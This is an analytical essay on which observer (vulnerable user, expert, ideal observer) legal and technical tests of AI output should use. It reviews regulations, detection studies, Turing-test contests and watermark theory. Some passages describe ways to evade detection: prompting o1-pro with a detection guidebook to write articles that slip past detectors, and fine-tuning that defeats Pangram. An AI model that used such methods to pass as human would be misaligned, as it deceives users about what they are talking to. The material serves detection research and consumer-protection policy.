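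When a practice targets or mainly affects a particular group, the FTC judges it by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. It judges the marketing of a supposed cure to terminally ill people by how it would affect them, since they may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims. It judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The EU guidelines include vulnerable people more readily, requiring only that they are likely to come across the output. If many elderly people happen to use a general-purpose chatbot, the EU's assessment would include them, but the FTC's rule for groups probably would not apply.

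One case in the FTC's statement resembles the problem of AI authorship. A company sold unmarked souvenirs in Alaska, and the complaint alleged that buyers would wrongly assume native Alaskans had made them by hand. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this, and they were unwilling to infer it from the souvenirs themselves. Sometimes only evidence from buyers can establish whether goods pass as handmade.

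California applies a similar standard to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* requires the operator to give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person using it would be misled into thinking it was. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose the AI whether or not a reasonable person would be misled, and repeat the reminder at least every three hours during continuing use. The rule for minors therefore doesn't depend on an observer. California has no equivalent rule for adults who are easily deceived, such as people with dementia, or for minors whose age the operator doesn't know.

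The law firm ZwillGen compares California's disclosure rule to those in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the EU, but California and the EU start from opposite defaults. If a chatbot leaves a typical adult user completely unsure whether it is human, the EU requires disclosure because the user is in doubt. California may not, because the user has not been misled into believing that the chatbot is human.

| Rule | Observer | When the company must disclose or mark |
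|---|---|---|
| AI Act, chatbots | Average member of the likely audience, with a safeguard for vulnerable users | Unless there is almost no doubt that it is AI |
| AI Act, deep fakes | Any significant part of the likely audience, including vulnerable people | If the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful |
| AI Act, marking | Detection software | Always, apart from exceptions such as minor editing |
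| SB 243, adults | Reasonable person | If the person would be misled |
| SB 243, known minors | None | Always |

Defaults also narrow the gap between the EU's rules for chatbots and deep fakes, so the choice of observer alone doesn't determine how strict a rule is. Using the average person as the observer is fairly lenient on a chatbot's provider, but the provider must disclose unless that person would be almost certain they were dealing with AI. A deep fake needs a label only if it meets the legal definition, which the Commission makes easier by including vulnerable people among the observers.

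Two developments in 2026 have extended these approaches. In September, California enacted further laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). In July, the FTC released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for public comment. Its central claim, quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, is that companies are likely to deceive consumers if, without adequate disclosure, they steer an AI system away from the objectives users reasonably expect. The FTC counts truthful and accurate output among those objectives.

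The proposal concerns an AI system's objectives, not whether users take it for a person, but it relies on the same reasonable consumer. It is an empirical question whether consumers hold the expectation that the FTC attributes to them, much like the question the Alaska complaint failed on.

### What an average hides

The first argument for protecting the most easily deceived people is that the harm falls on them. A fraudster who can use AI to hold a million conversations at little cost needs to fool only a few thousand people, and everyone else's scepticism doesn't protect those victims. They may also be the people least able to notice the fraud or recover from it. A notice that the speaker is a machine costs the company little and takes other users a moment to read, but without it a confused user could lose their savings.

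Averages can hide these people almost completely. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's users have a d′ of 2, the other 5% have a d′ of 0, and nobody leans towards either answer. The skilled users put their cut-off midway between the two humps, one standard deviation below the average AI output, so their fooling rate is Φ(−1) ≈ 16%. The others are guessing, and AI outputs fool them 50% of the time. The overall rate is

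0.95 × 15.9% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 17.6%

If every user had a d′ of 2, the fooling rate would be 15.9%, so the weak group adds less than two percentage points. Pooling everyone's answers gives a d′ of about 1.86. A tester would get the same result if all users were equally skilled and slightly worse than the majority here. A rule that allowed a fooling rate of up to 20% would pass this chatbot, even if the group with no ability grew to 12% of users.

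The example assumes that members of the weak group are as ready to say "AI" as "human". If they instead leaned towards "human" as much as the online teammates in Yan and colleagues' study (c ≈ 0.54), AI outputs would fool them about 71% of the time, but the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point, to 18.6%.

Averaging ability over the whole audience gives a d′ of 1.9, and AI outputs would fool a user with that ability 17% of the time, compared with 16% for the majority. Lowering the average to allow for vulnerable people, as the European Commission asks providers to do, therefore makes hardly any difference when those people are few. Under the EU's chatbot rule, nearly all their protection seems to come from the separate provision that denies the provider its exception.

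The outcome under the FTC's approach depends heavily on which consumers it considers. If a company aims its chatbot at the weak group, it misleads half of the relevant consumers. If it offers the same chatbot to everyone, the people it fools in that group are only 2.5% of the audience, which might not count as a significant minority on its own.

An evaluator who reported only the weak group's rate, however, would miss most of the people the chatbot deceives. Of every 1,000 users who each see one AI output, about 176 take it for human, and 151 of those belong to the skilled majority. Reporting both the average and the weak group's rate avoids this omission and also guards against a model that learns to deceive a small susceptible group while behaving well with everyone else.

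### Nobody fooled out of sixty

Even a tester who wants to protect the weak group may fail to notice that it exists. Suppose a provider shows its chatbot to 60 randomly chosen users, one conversation each, and nobody takes it for a person. If the chatbot fools a fraction p of all users, the chance that it fools none of the 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is about 5% when p is 4.9%. So by the usual 95% standard, the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 5%, which would be almost 50,000 people for a chatbot with a million users.

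Suppose a chatbot never fools 95% of users, while the other 5% can only guess and are wrong half the time. The true fooling rate is 2.5%, but the chance that nobody in a random sample of 60 makes a mistake is 0.975⁶⁰, or about 22%. The average sample would include only three people from the 5%, too few to estimate how often the chatbot fools that group.

Recruiting 60 people from the weak group itself would reveal the problem almost at once, but the tester has to know where to find them. Testers can start by recruiting by age and disability, though these only roughly indicate who is easily deceived. Jones and Bergen found no trait that consistently predicted accuracy, but their participants were students and Prolific workers, whose results are weak evidence of how children or people with dementia would do.

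### The Danish pastry objection

The main argument against protecting the most easily deceived is that almost any honest statement will mislead someone, so nearly everything would count as deceptive. The FTC illustrates this with a decision from 1963. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker elsewhere who sells "Danish pastry" is not deceiving the public.

Signal detection theory strengthens the objection. A large enough audience will probably include someone who takes every chatbot for a person. That observer is fooled 100% of the time, whether by ELIZA or by GPT-4.5 with a carefully written persona. A threshold set by the most easily deceived person therefore can't distinguish a skilled imitation from a crude one, and it gives a company no reason to make its chatbot easier to recognise. It would also require notices almost everywhere. The European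 Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people see so many notices that they stop reading them, and that would harm the people the notices are meant to help.

This seems a decisive objection to using the single most easily deceived person, but a much weaker one to using a vulnerable group. The laws have several ways to avoid that extreme. The FTC asks how a *reasonable* member of the group would respond, and it ignores false beliefs that are unlikely to affect anyone's choices. The European Commission excludes some content regardless of audience. Under its guidelines, a realistic video of an elephant driving a car is not a deep fake because it has no potential to mislead, even though a four-year-old might well believe it.

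The pastry example also fits AI less well as imitation improves. The FTC can dismiss a mistake about a pastry's origin as outlandish. But GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73% of its games against interrogators who knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine, and it would be odd to call most of those interrogators unreasonable. When an imitation is that good, the average user and the vulnerable user will often agree, so the choice between them matters less. It matters most for mediocre imitations, which fool a substantial minority but not the average user.

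Protecting a group also requires a way to define it that does not depend on the results of a single experiment. A tester who labels the people who did worst in one experiment as easily deceived may be picking out people who were unlucky. If all 284 of Jones and Bergen's interrogators had guessed at random in four games each, about 18 of them would have been wrong every time. Those 18 would look gullible, but in a second round of games they would do as well as anyone else. A tester therefore needs to choose the group by something known beforehand, such as age, or test the same people often enough to separate poor ability from bad luck.

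## The case for the expert examiner

If a company claims that nobody can tell its system's writing from a person's, one person who reliably can is enough to refute it. A poor average score among ordinary users doesn't rule out such a person, so supporters of the expert examiner want to test the claim on the people most likely to disprove it.

Supporters of expert examiners also argue that expert results should be more stable than those of ordinary users, which differed a good deal between Jones and Bergen's students and Prolific workers. They add that expert skill can spread. If an examiner can spot a difference today, other people may be able to learn to see it or hire someone who can, so output that fools only amateurs may not fool them for long.

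The strength of these arguments depends on what makes someone an expert. It could be unusual natural ability, long exposure to AI output, or knowledge of the subject matter, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### A gift for faces

Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 283 of them, along with 381 people of typical ability. The super-recognisers had all scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more face tests. The AI faces came from StyleGAN3, an image generator released in 2021.

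Some participants saw one face at a time and said whether it was real. Others saw a real face and an AI face side by side and picked the AI one. For each task, a separate group first had about five minutes of training. The training pointed out flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave feedback on practice faces. The table shows the average d′ for the super-recognisers and the typical participants recruited through Prolific.

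| Participants | One face at a time | Two faces side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, untrained | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| Typical, trained | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Without training, the super-recognisers, who are some of the best face recognisers available, did no better than chance. They did avoid the mistake of typical participants, who found the AI faces more convincing than the real ones. With training, their accuracy was about 64% in both tasks.

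The training helped both groups by a similar amount. Separately, it removed a bias towards answering "real". Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers rely on something other than the flaws, since people who already noticed the flaws would have gained less from hearing about them. The trained and untrained groups were different people, but better recruits can't explain the improvement, because the trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some of the face tests. Nobody has yet checked whether the improvement lasts.

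### Long exposure to AI text

The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study did far better. The team first gave 60 articles to five people with varied backgrounds. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and their results were close to guessing: they labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost perfect. The team then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's, and all four did well on the same articles.

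On average, the five experienced readers caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled 3% of the human ones. These rates give a d′ of about 3.3, compared with about 0.1 for the other four readers. One excellent reader could have been an outlier, but four more with similar experience are much harder to dismiss. It's less clear that exposure caused the skill. People who edit for a living may read more closely than others, and comparing nine freelancers can't separate the two explanations.

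The most impressive result came from pooling the five readers' verdicts. Across all 300 articles, each reader made between 12 and 64 mistakes, but the majority verdict was wrong only once. Voting works this well when the judges are better than chance and make different mistakes. If these readers' mistakes were independent, we would expect a majority of them to be wrong on one or two articles in 300, which is close to the actual result. Their written explanations suggest that their mistakes differed because they looked for different things. One reader noticed that the AI articles kept using the names Emily and Sarah, another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third looked at how the article flowed.

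However, voting can't make up for skill that the judges lack, and if they share an illusion, the majority will be wrong more often than a single judge. In the face study, typical untrained participants picked out the AI face in 42% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, the majority verdict of five such people would be right in only 35% of pairs.

Russell and colleagues also tried to fool their own panel. They compiled the readers' clues into a guidebook, gave it to o1-pro and told the model to write articles that would get past someone using it. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 77% on ordinary o1-pro articles to 47% on these. The panel's majority vote still caught all 30 AI articles and labeled none of the human ones as AI, even though Annotator 3 missed every AI article in the batch.

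This is good evidence that people can buy expert detection. Each reader earned $2 an article, so a panel of five costs $10, and a commercial detector called Pangram was about as accurate as the panel. The evidence that people can learn the skill is weaker. *Beyond Detection* (2026) draws on this study to argue that recognising AI text should become a core skill for teachers and students, but nobody had taught these five readers to do it. When the team gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to detect AI text, its hit rate rose only from 71% to 76%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 9%. A student might use the guidebook better than GPT-4o did, but the skill evidently involves more than a list of clues.

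### Knowing the subject

Radiologists have spent years learning to see what other people miss in an X-ray, which is a reason to consider them as examiners of fake ones. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them AI-made, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set that included fakes made with ChatGPT, without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% brought up AI-generated images. Once they knew that some of the images were fake, their average accuracy was 75%.

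Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%. With 154 images in the set, that range is much too wide to be luck, so some radiologists were better than others. But years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40, did not predict who did better. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that familiarity with AI did not predict it either, and that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. Their training had taught them to diagnose patients, which is a different skill from recognizing where an image came from.

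Newer image models are probably harder to catch. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, mixed 320 real chest X-rays with 1,280 fakes from recent OpenAI and Google models and showed them to four radiologists one at a time. The radiologists called 45.0% of the fakes and 7.6% of the real X-rays "AI". That gives d′ ≈ 1.31 and c ≈ 0.78, so they had considerable ability but were reluctant to use the label, even though four in five of the images deserved it. (They did not know the proportion.)

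The best fakes were real X-rays of healthy people to which the model had added signs of disease. The radiologists caught only 34% of these, compared with 56% of the fakes made from a text description alone. Individual radiologists missed between 49% and 88% of the altered X-rays. They also agreed poorly with one another, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this variation may reflect different cut-offs rather than different abilities. Yet when Wang and colleagues put each altered X-ray that a radiologist had missed next to a real one showing the same disease, the radiologist picked out the fake 82% of the time.

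Many other panels of subject experts do worse. In the studies that Ramos reviewed, surgeons judging manuscripts were right 54% of the time, medical school admissions readers judging personal statements 56%, and security professionals judging phishing material 57%. The most striking exceptions are panels of two. The two poets with a perfect score had only one AI poem to identify, and two people tossing coins would both get it right a quarter of the time. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99% on personal statements, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the sample is still very small.

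Most subject experts may lack practice with AI output. In *Using a Visual Turing Test*, a study of synthetic heart scans, nine cardiologists did no better than chance. None of them had heard of the technique that produced the scans, and their accuracy rose by about 20% on a second attempt. This is consistent with Tordjman's finding that familiarity with AI made no difference, because a radiologist can use chatbots every day without ever having seen an AI-made X-ray.

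### Experts in Turing-style contests

The organisers of Turing-style contests have mostly followed Turing in not requiring expert judges. Those who ran the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, advertised in a newspaper for judges and chose ten people with no special expertise in computer science. Shieber (1994), a referee at the contest, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Every program and person was limited to one topic, and the rules banned "trickery or guile". Five of the ten judges mistook the winning program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", for a person, and three mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer.

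Shieber reports that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people, because the programs relied on tricks familiar from ELIZA, such as repeating the judge's own words. But an expert on the panel might have had trouble proving it. When Shieber asked the winning programmer how he would unmask his own program, the programmer suggested two methods, both of which were against the rules. An examiner needs to know where to probe and be free to do so. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee for three of the early contests, later called them a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test in his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008).

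Shieber also recalls an earlier experiment that did use experts, but with the wrong expertise. Psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with real paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated one, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. PARRY often failed to respond to what people said to it, but so do people with paranoia. Because the psychiatrists knew the illness, they could attribute these failures to it, whereas a programmer might have recognised them at once as faults in a program.

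Later proposals are more demanding. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the three people. The judges need no particular expertise, but a committee with a member from each side appoints them, so Kapor's side can press for good judges.

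Long interviews don't make up for having only three judges. If each judge had a 30% chance of taking the machine for a person, the machine would fool at least two of them about 22% of the time, though it would also have to pass the ranking test.

*When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires conversations of at least two hours and judges with an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. The human participants must have the same expertise and do their best to show that they are human. This is probably the strictest choice of judges anyone has proposed for a conversational test. One estimate from 175 forecasters put the first pass in May 2029.

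The pass mark is lenient, though, even when the judges are strict. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the people. With five people taking part, the AI only has to avoid last place in half the judges' rankings. Under the equal-width model behind d′, judges who put it last exactly half the time would have a d′ of about 1.2 and would pick it out about 80% of the time when comparing it with one person. A machine that judges identified that often would fail badly under Jones and Bergen's rule.

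### Proving that an expert is one

The most practical objection to the expert standard is that people judge their own expertise poorly. The four inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the experienced readers' 4.4. Online, people who accuse a text of being AI-made rarely have to prove that they can tell. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which studies such accusations in Amazon reviews, does not settle whether the accusers can recognise AI writing or only think they can.

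Job titles are not much better. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, cite research in which passport officers, police officers and bank tellers were no better than students at matching faces. They chose people by testing them instead. They gave three face tests to 1,600 Australian police employees, and only 15 scored far above average on all three. Eleven of those 15 took further tests in the laboratory. When asked whether a face matched any in a list of lookalikes, the eleven averaged 73%, compared with 65% for a group of 38 chosen by a looser rule, and they did as well as professional forensic examiners. The same approach would work for AI detection. A tester can give candidates material of known origin, appoint only those who do well, and then check them again on fresh material in case the first result was luck.

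A qualification of this kind goes out of date. Gray and colleagues note that super-recognisers did better than chance on StyleGAN2 faces in an earlier study, but their own untrained super-recognisers were at chance on faces from its successor. For text, the clearest warning comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers compared short literary passages by trained writers and by AI. They were asked which passage was better, so the results concern taste rather than the ability to detect AI text.

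The first results support the claim that experts are more stable. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, and they agreed on quality more than the general readers did (a kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08). Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. The trained readers still agreed with each other, but they now slightly preferred the AI's writing. Pangram, which had caught 97% of the earlier AI passages, caught 3% of the new ones.

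Skill doesn't transfer reliably between kinds of material either. Gray and colleagues cite a study in which super-recognisers were no better than other people at spotting deepfake videos. Dunn's police super-recognisers were only somewhat better than students at matching people by their bodies when the face was hidden. Even a change of AI model can reduce accuracy. One of Russell's experienced readers, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, missed 20% of Claude's articles and wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles in the same batch as AI-generated. The majority vote of the five readers was still correct on all 60 articles.

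A supporter of the expert standard can accept all of this and ask for a panel that has recently qualified on the same medium and on current models. That seems reasonable, and with that requirement a narrower claim about stability still holds. Individual experts vary widely, but the majority of Russell's panel caught at least 29 of the 30 AI articles in every batch. Those articles came from models now about two years old, so the panel would have to qualify again before its verdict on a 2026 model carried the same weight.

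### People who never ask an expert

Making sure the panel is qualified does not satisfy those who prefer ordinary users as observers, because they care about the people an output actually fools. Most radiologists who had no reason to suspect a fake did not mention one, and an insurer's clerk looking at the same X-ray would be unlikely to do better.

Supporters of the expert standard can reply that examiners protect people who never consult them. When a fake video of a politician spreads, one capable examiner can expose it and newspapers can tell everyone else. This is a good reply for public material, provided the exposure reaches people before the fake does harm. It fails for private conversations, such as those with the companion chatbots and fraudsters discussed in the previous section, because no examiner reads them.

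Experts may also still be able to tell AI from humans long after their success has stopped being reassuring. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about forecasts of advanced AI, notes that there could be ways to tell an AI from a human even after AI has transformed the economy or become capable of taking over the world. In that case, someone who waited for AI to pass an expert-judged test before worrying about it would have waited too long.

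None of this weakens the expert's role in testing a claim that output is indistinguishable from human work. But a panel that finds no difference hasn't proved the claim. The radiologists who missed an altered X-ray could usually identify it once they had a real one to compare it with, and a better examiner might not have needed the comparison.

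## The case for the ideal observer

When an expert panel finds no difference between AI output and human work, a better judge might still find one. The ideal observer removes this doubt because, by definition, no other judge with the same information can do better. If the ideal observer has to guess, so does every user, specialist and present or future detector, and the output really is indistinguishable from human work. The standard is also stable, because the best possible score on a given kind of material changes only if the material does, whereas users learn and experts' qualifications go out of date.

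### The best possible rule

Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, build an ideal observer from three parts: a description of how the world produces what the observer sees, a task with a cost for each kind of mistake, and the decision rule that keeps the average cost as low as possible. For authorship, Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, pictures the first part as two lotteries over every possible text. The human lottery gives each text x a probability P_H(x), and the AI lottery gives it a probability P_A(x). The ideal observer knows both and divides one by the other to get the likelihood ratio:

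likelihood ratio = P_A(x) / P_H(x)

A ratio of 4 means that the AI source is four times as likely as the human source to produce that text. The observer calls a text "AI" if its ratio is above a cut-off.

To see why no other rule does better, suppose people and a chatbot answer the same question and can give only three kinds of reply.

| Reply | Share of human replies | Share of AI replies | Likelihood ratio |
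|---|---|---|---|
| Slangy | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Plain | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Polished | 10% | 40% | 4 |

Suppose a judge may label no more than 10% of human replies "AI". Labeling polished replies "AI" up to this limit catches 40% of the AI replies. Labeling a quarter of the plain replies instead catches 10%, and labeling a fifth of the slangy ones catches 4%. The likelihood ratio is the number of AI replies caught per false alarm, so the judge catches the most by starting with the highest-ratio replies and working down until reaching the limit. Any other plan with the same limit replaces some high-ratio replies with lower-ratio ones, so it can't catch more.

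This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) applies it to detecting AI text and to determining whether a text was in a model's training data, and finds that the same test is best for both.

The right cut-off depends on how common AI texts are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, Landy's derivation implies that the observer should say "AI" when the likelihood ratio is higher than the number of human texts per AI text. That number is 9 when one text in ten comes from AI. If the evidence is also fairly weak, with a d′ of 1, only 4.5% of AI texts have a ratio above 9. The ideal observer misses the rest, which is a fooling rate of over 95%, even though no judge with the same evidence would make fewer mistakes overall.

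A tester who adopts the ideal observer should therefore set the threshold in terms of d′, AUC or balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the share of human texts called human).

### Fifty messages

The theory dates from the 1950s, when engineers and mathematicians wanted to know how well any receiver could pick a signal out of a noisy channel. Landy lists a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox among the earliest work, and a 1966 book by Green and Swets as the classic summary. Vision researchers then used the ideal observer as a benchmark for the senses. Kersten and Mamassian describe how Horace Barlow showed in the early 1960s that people seeing in near darkness come so close to this benchmark that he could rule out any theory in which the eye needs more than a few photons to register a light.

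The benchmark is particularly demanding for long conversations, because the ideal observer forgets nothing. Suppose that each message in a chat carries only a little evidence about its author, with a d′ of 0.3. If the observer sees one message from a person and one from an AI system, the chance of picking out the AI is

Φ(0.3/√2) ≈ 58%

Now suppose there are fifty messages from each, and that they are independent. The observer multiplies the fifty likelihood ratios together or, equivalently, adds up their logarithms. The gap between the average AI total and the average human total is fifty times the gap for one message. The random scatter in the totals is only √50 ≈ 7 times as large, because chance variations partly cancel out. So d′ grows by a factor of 50/√50 = √50:

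d′ = 0.3 × √50 ≈ 2.1, and Φ(2.1/√2) ≈ 93%

A chatbot that nearly passes on single messages therefore fails badly on a whole conversation, although no message in it is any less humanlike.

Efficiency, the usual measure for comparing a real judge with the ideal one, uses the same arithmetic. Kersten and Mamassian define it as the number of samples the ideal observer needs, divided by the number the real judge needs to do equally well. A judge who gets a d′ of 0.15 from each message, half of the ideal observer's 0.3, needs 200 messages to reach the 2.1 that the ideal observer reaches with 50, so the judge's efficiency is 25%. When the noise follows a normal distribution, efficiency equals the square of the ratio between the judge's d′ and the ideal observer's, here 0.5². Because efficiency accounts for how hard the task is, it can be used to compare judges who worked on quite different material.

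### How far apart the two kinds of text are

d′ describes how well the ideal observer can do when the distributions are normal. For real text, we need a measure that doesn't assume a particular distribution, such as total variation distance (TV). TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person produces the text and the probability that the AI does. It is 0 if people and the AI produce each text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. In the example with three kinds of reply, the differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, so TV is 0.3.

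TV is also the largest gap that any rule can open up between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In the example, calling only the polished replies "AI" gives rates of 40% and 10%, a gap of 0.3. It follows that

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

which is 65% in the example. The remaining 35% comes from overlap between the two sources. Schnell stresses that a cleverer detector can't remove it, because the information isn't in the text.

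In 2023 this distance became the subject of a dispute about whether AI text is detectable at all. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used it to derive a limit on the AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, so the ROC curve cannot rise above the line parallel to the diagonal and TV above it. The region above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, and subtracting its area from 1 gives the formula for the limit. In the example with three replies, the limit is 0.755 and the ideal observer's actual AUC is 0.71.

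An AUC above 0.9 therefore requires a TV of more than 0.55, and with a TV of 0.2 even the ideal observer's AUC is below 0.7. Supporting accusations of plagiarism requires a much higher TV. For example, a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags only 1% of human ones needs a TV of at least 0.89.

These results are mathematical and undisputed. The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better models write text closer to human text, which has less support. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found that it fell as the models got larger. But they called the true distance "extremely challenging" to estimate, so they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This discards nearly everything a reader would notice. Merging words can only hide differences, so the distance between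 full texts could be much larger and may not have fallen in the same way.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied within weeks, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), that the limit applies to a single sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, however small the TV is for one post. The number of posts needed for a given AUC rises roughly as 1/TV², so halving the TV for one post roughly quadruples the number needed but never makes detection impossible.

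Their experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size. In one, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% on single passages to 97% on pairs, but under the equal-width model, a second independent passage should raise it to only about 81%. The classifier may have been poor on single passages, or the same passages may have appeared in both the training and test pairs.

The independence assumption matters even more. Suppose that the fifty messages in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, because each person, and each character that an AI plays, has a consistent style. The ideal observer's forced-choice accuracy then falls from 93% to 73%, and no number of further messages can bring it above 75%, because later messages mostly repeat what the earlier ones revealed about the style. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent text, but they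 assume that it divides into independent groups, such as paragraphs on different topics, which is doubtful for one person's messages.

Later work has continued both lines of argument. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) takes the pessimistic side, and argues that detection is transient because language models are trained to match human text. This is largely true of the first stage of training, but companies then train their chatbots to be helpful and polite, which can easily move them away from how most people write. Pangram's failure to detect text from ChatGPT fine-tuned on individual authors is more worrying, because that training aimed at human style.

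Schnell sees no contradiction between the two 2023 results, since one concerns sources that move closer together and the other concerns how much evidence it takes to tell them apart at whatever distance remains. That seems right, but the practical question remains open because neither result establishes the distance for any current model.

### What the ideal observer knows

To define an ideal observer, the tester has to specify what the observer knows and sees, including which group of people the observer compares the AI with. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, and recalls a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%,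 so adding AI text made the essays look more human to the detectors. Another team built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions exam. These detectors were almost perfect at telling human essays from ChatGPT essays, and showed no sign of putting non-native speakers at a disadvantage. The two studies drew their texts from different populations, so each has its own ideal observer.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, analyses an observer who doesn't know what sort of person might have written the text. Suppose that 10% of students write in a way that lies within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI output. Any detector that catches 80% of AI essays must flag at least 75% of the honest essays by those students, and so at least 7.5% of honest essays overall. If the university caps every student's false-alarm rate at 1%, the detector can catch at most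 6% of AI essays. Garland chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Escaping these limits requires changing what the observer sees, for instance by adding earlier essays by the same student.

Knowledge of the AI matters as much. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. An observer who has the model and the prompt can therefore calculate P_A(x) exactly. An observer who knows only that the text might come from some AI system has to average over many models and prompts. Averaging never increases the distance from human text and usually reduces it, so this observer usually makes more mistakes, even though both are ideal.

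Having the watermark key can help an observer more than anything else. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding word determine which half of the vocabulary is "green", and the model favours green words. A person writing 200 words without knowing the key will use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7. A model that chooses green words 70% of the time will use about 140, which is more than five standard deviations higher. An observer who has the key can count the green words and will hardly ever make a mistake, even when the text may look normal to everyone else.

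*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (2026) derives the lowest possible error for observers who share such a key, given a limit on how far the watermark may distort the text. Even with the key, calculating the exact likelihood ratio can require running the model. *TANGO* (2026) presents a watermark for a newer type of language model, replaces that calculation with a simple count, and shows that the count test agrees with the likelihood ratio test under three approximations.

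The tester must also decide how much text the observer gets and whether the observer may ask questions. Schnell contrasts a detector, which only sees a finished essay, with Turing's interrogator, who can follow up a surprising answer. The best questioning strategy produces the largest TV between the human's and the machine's transcripts. Freedom to adapt the questions cannot make the best strategy worse, because the interrogator could always stick to a fixed list. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, give an extreme case in which an agent recognises its own copies by asking for a password that only they know, so an impostor that matches the copies in every other respect still fails.

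### Judges with limited computing power

The ideal observer described so far has unlimited time to calculate, and that can determine whether it can tell two sources apart. For example, cryptographers routinely use programs that stretch a random 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. Such a program has only 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, a tiny share of all million-bit sequences, so the TV between its output and true randomness is almost exactly 1. An ideal observer would try every key and hardly ever be wrong. If the program is well designed, no known method does noticeably better than guessing in any feasible amount of time.

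Cryptographers therefore use a weaker standard, computational indistinguishability. Two sources meet it if no judge within a stated limit on computing power can tell them apart better than chance by more than a small margin, usually written ε. For most purposes this standard is also more sensible for AI text, since nobody can make use of a difference that would take longer than the age of the universe to find.

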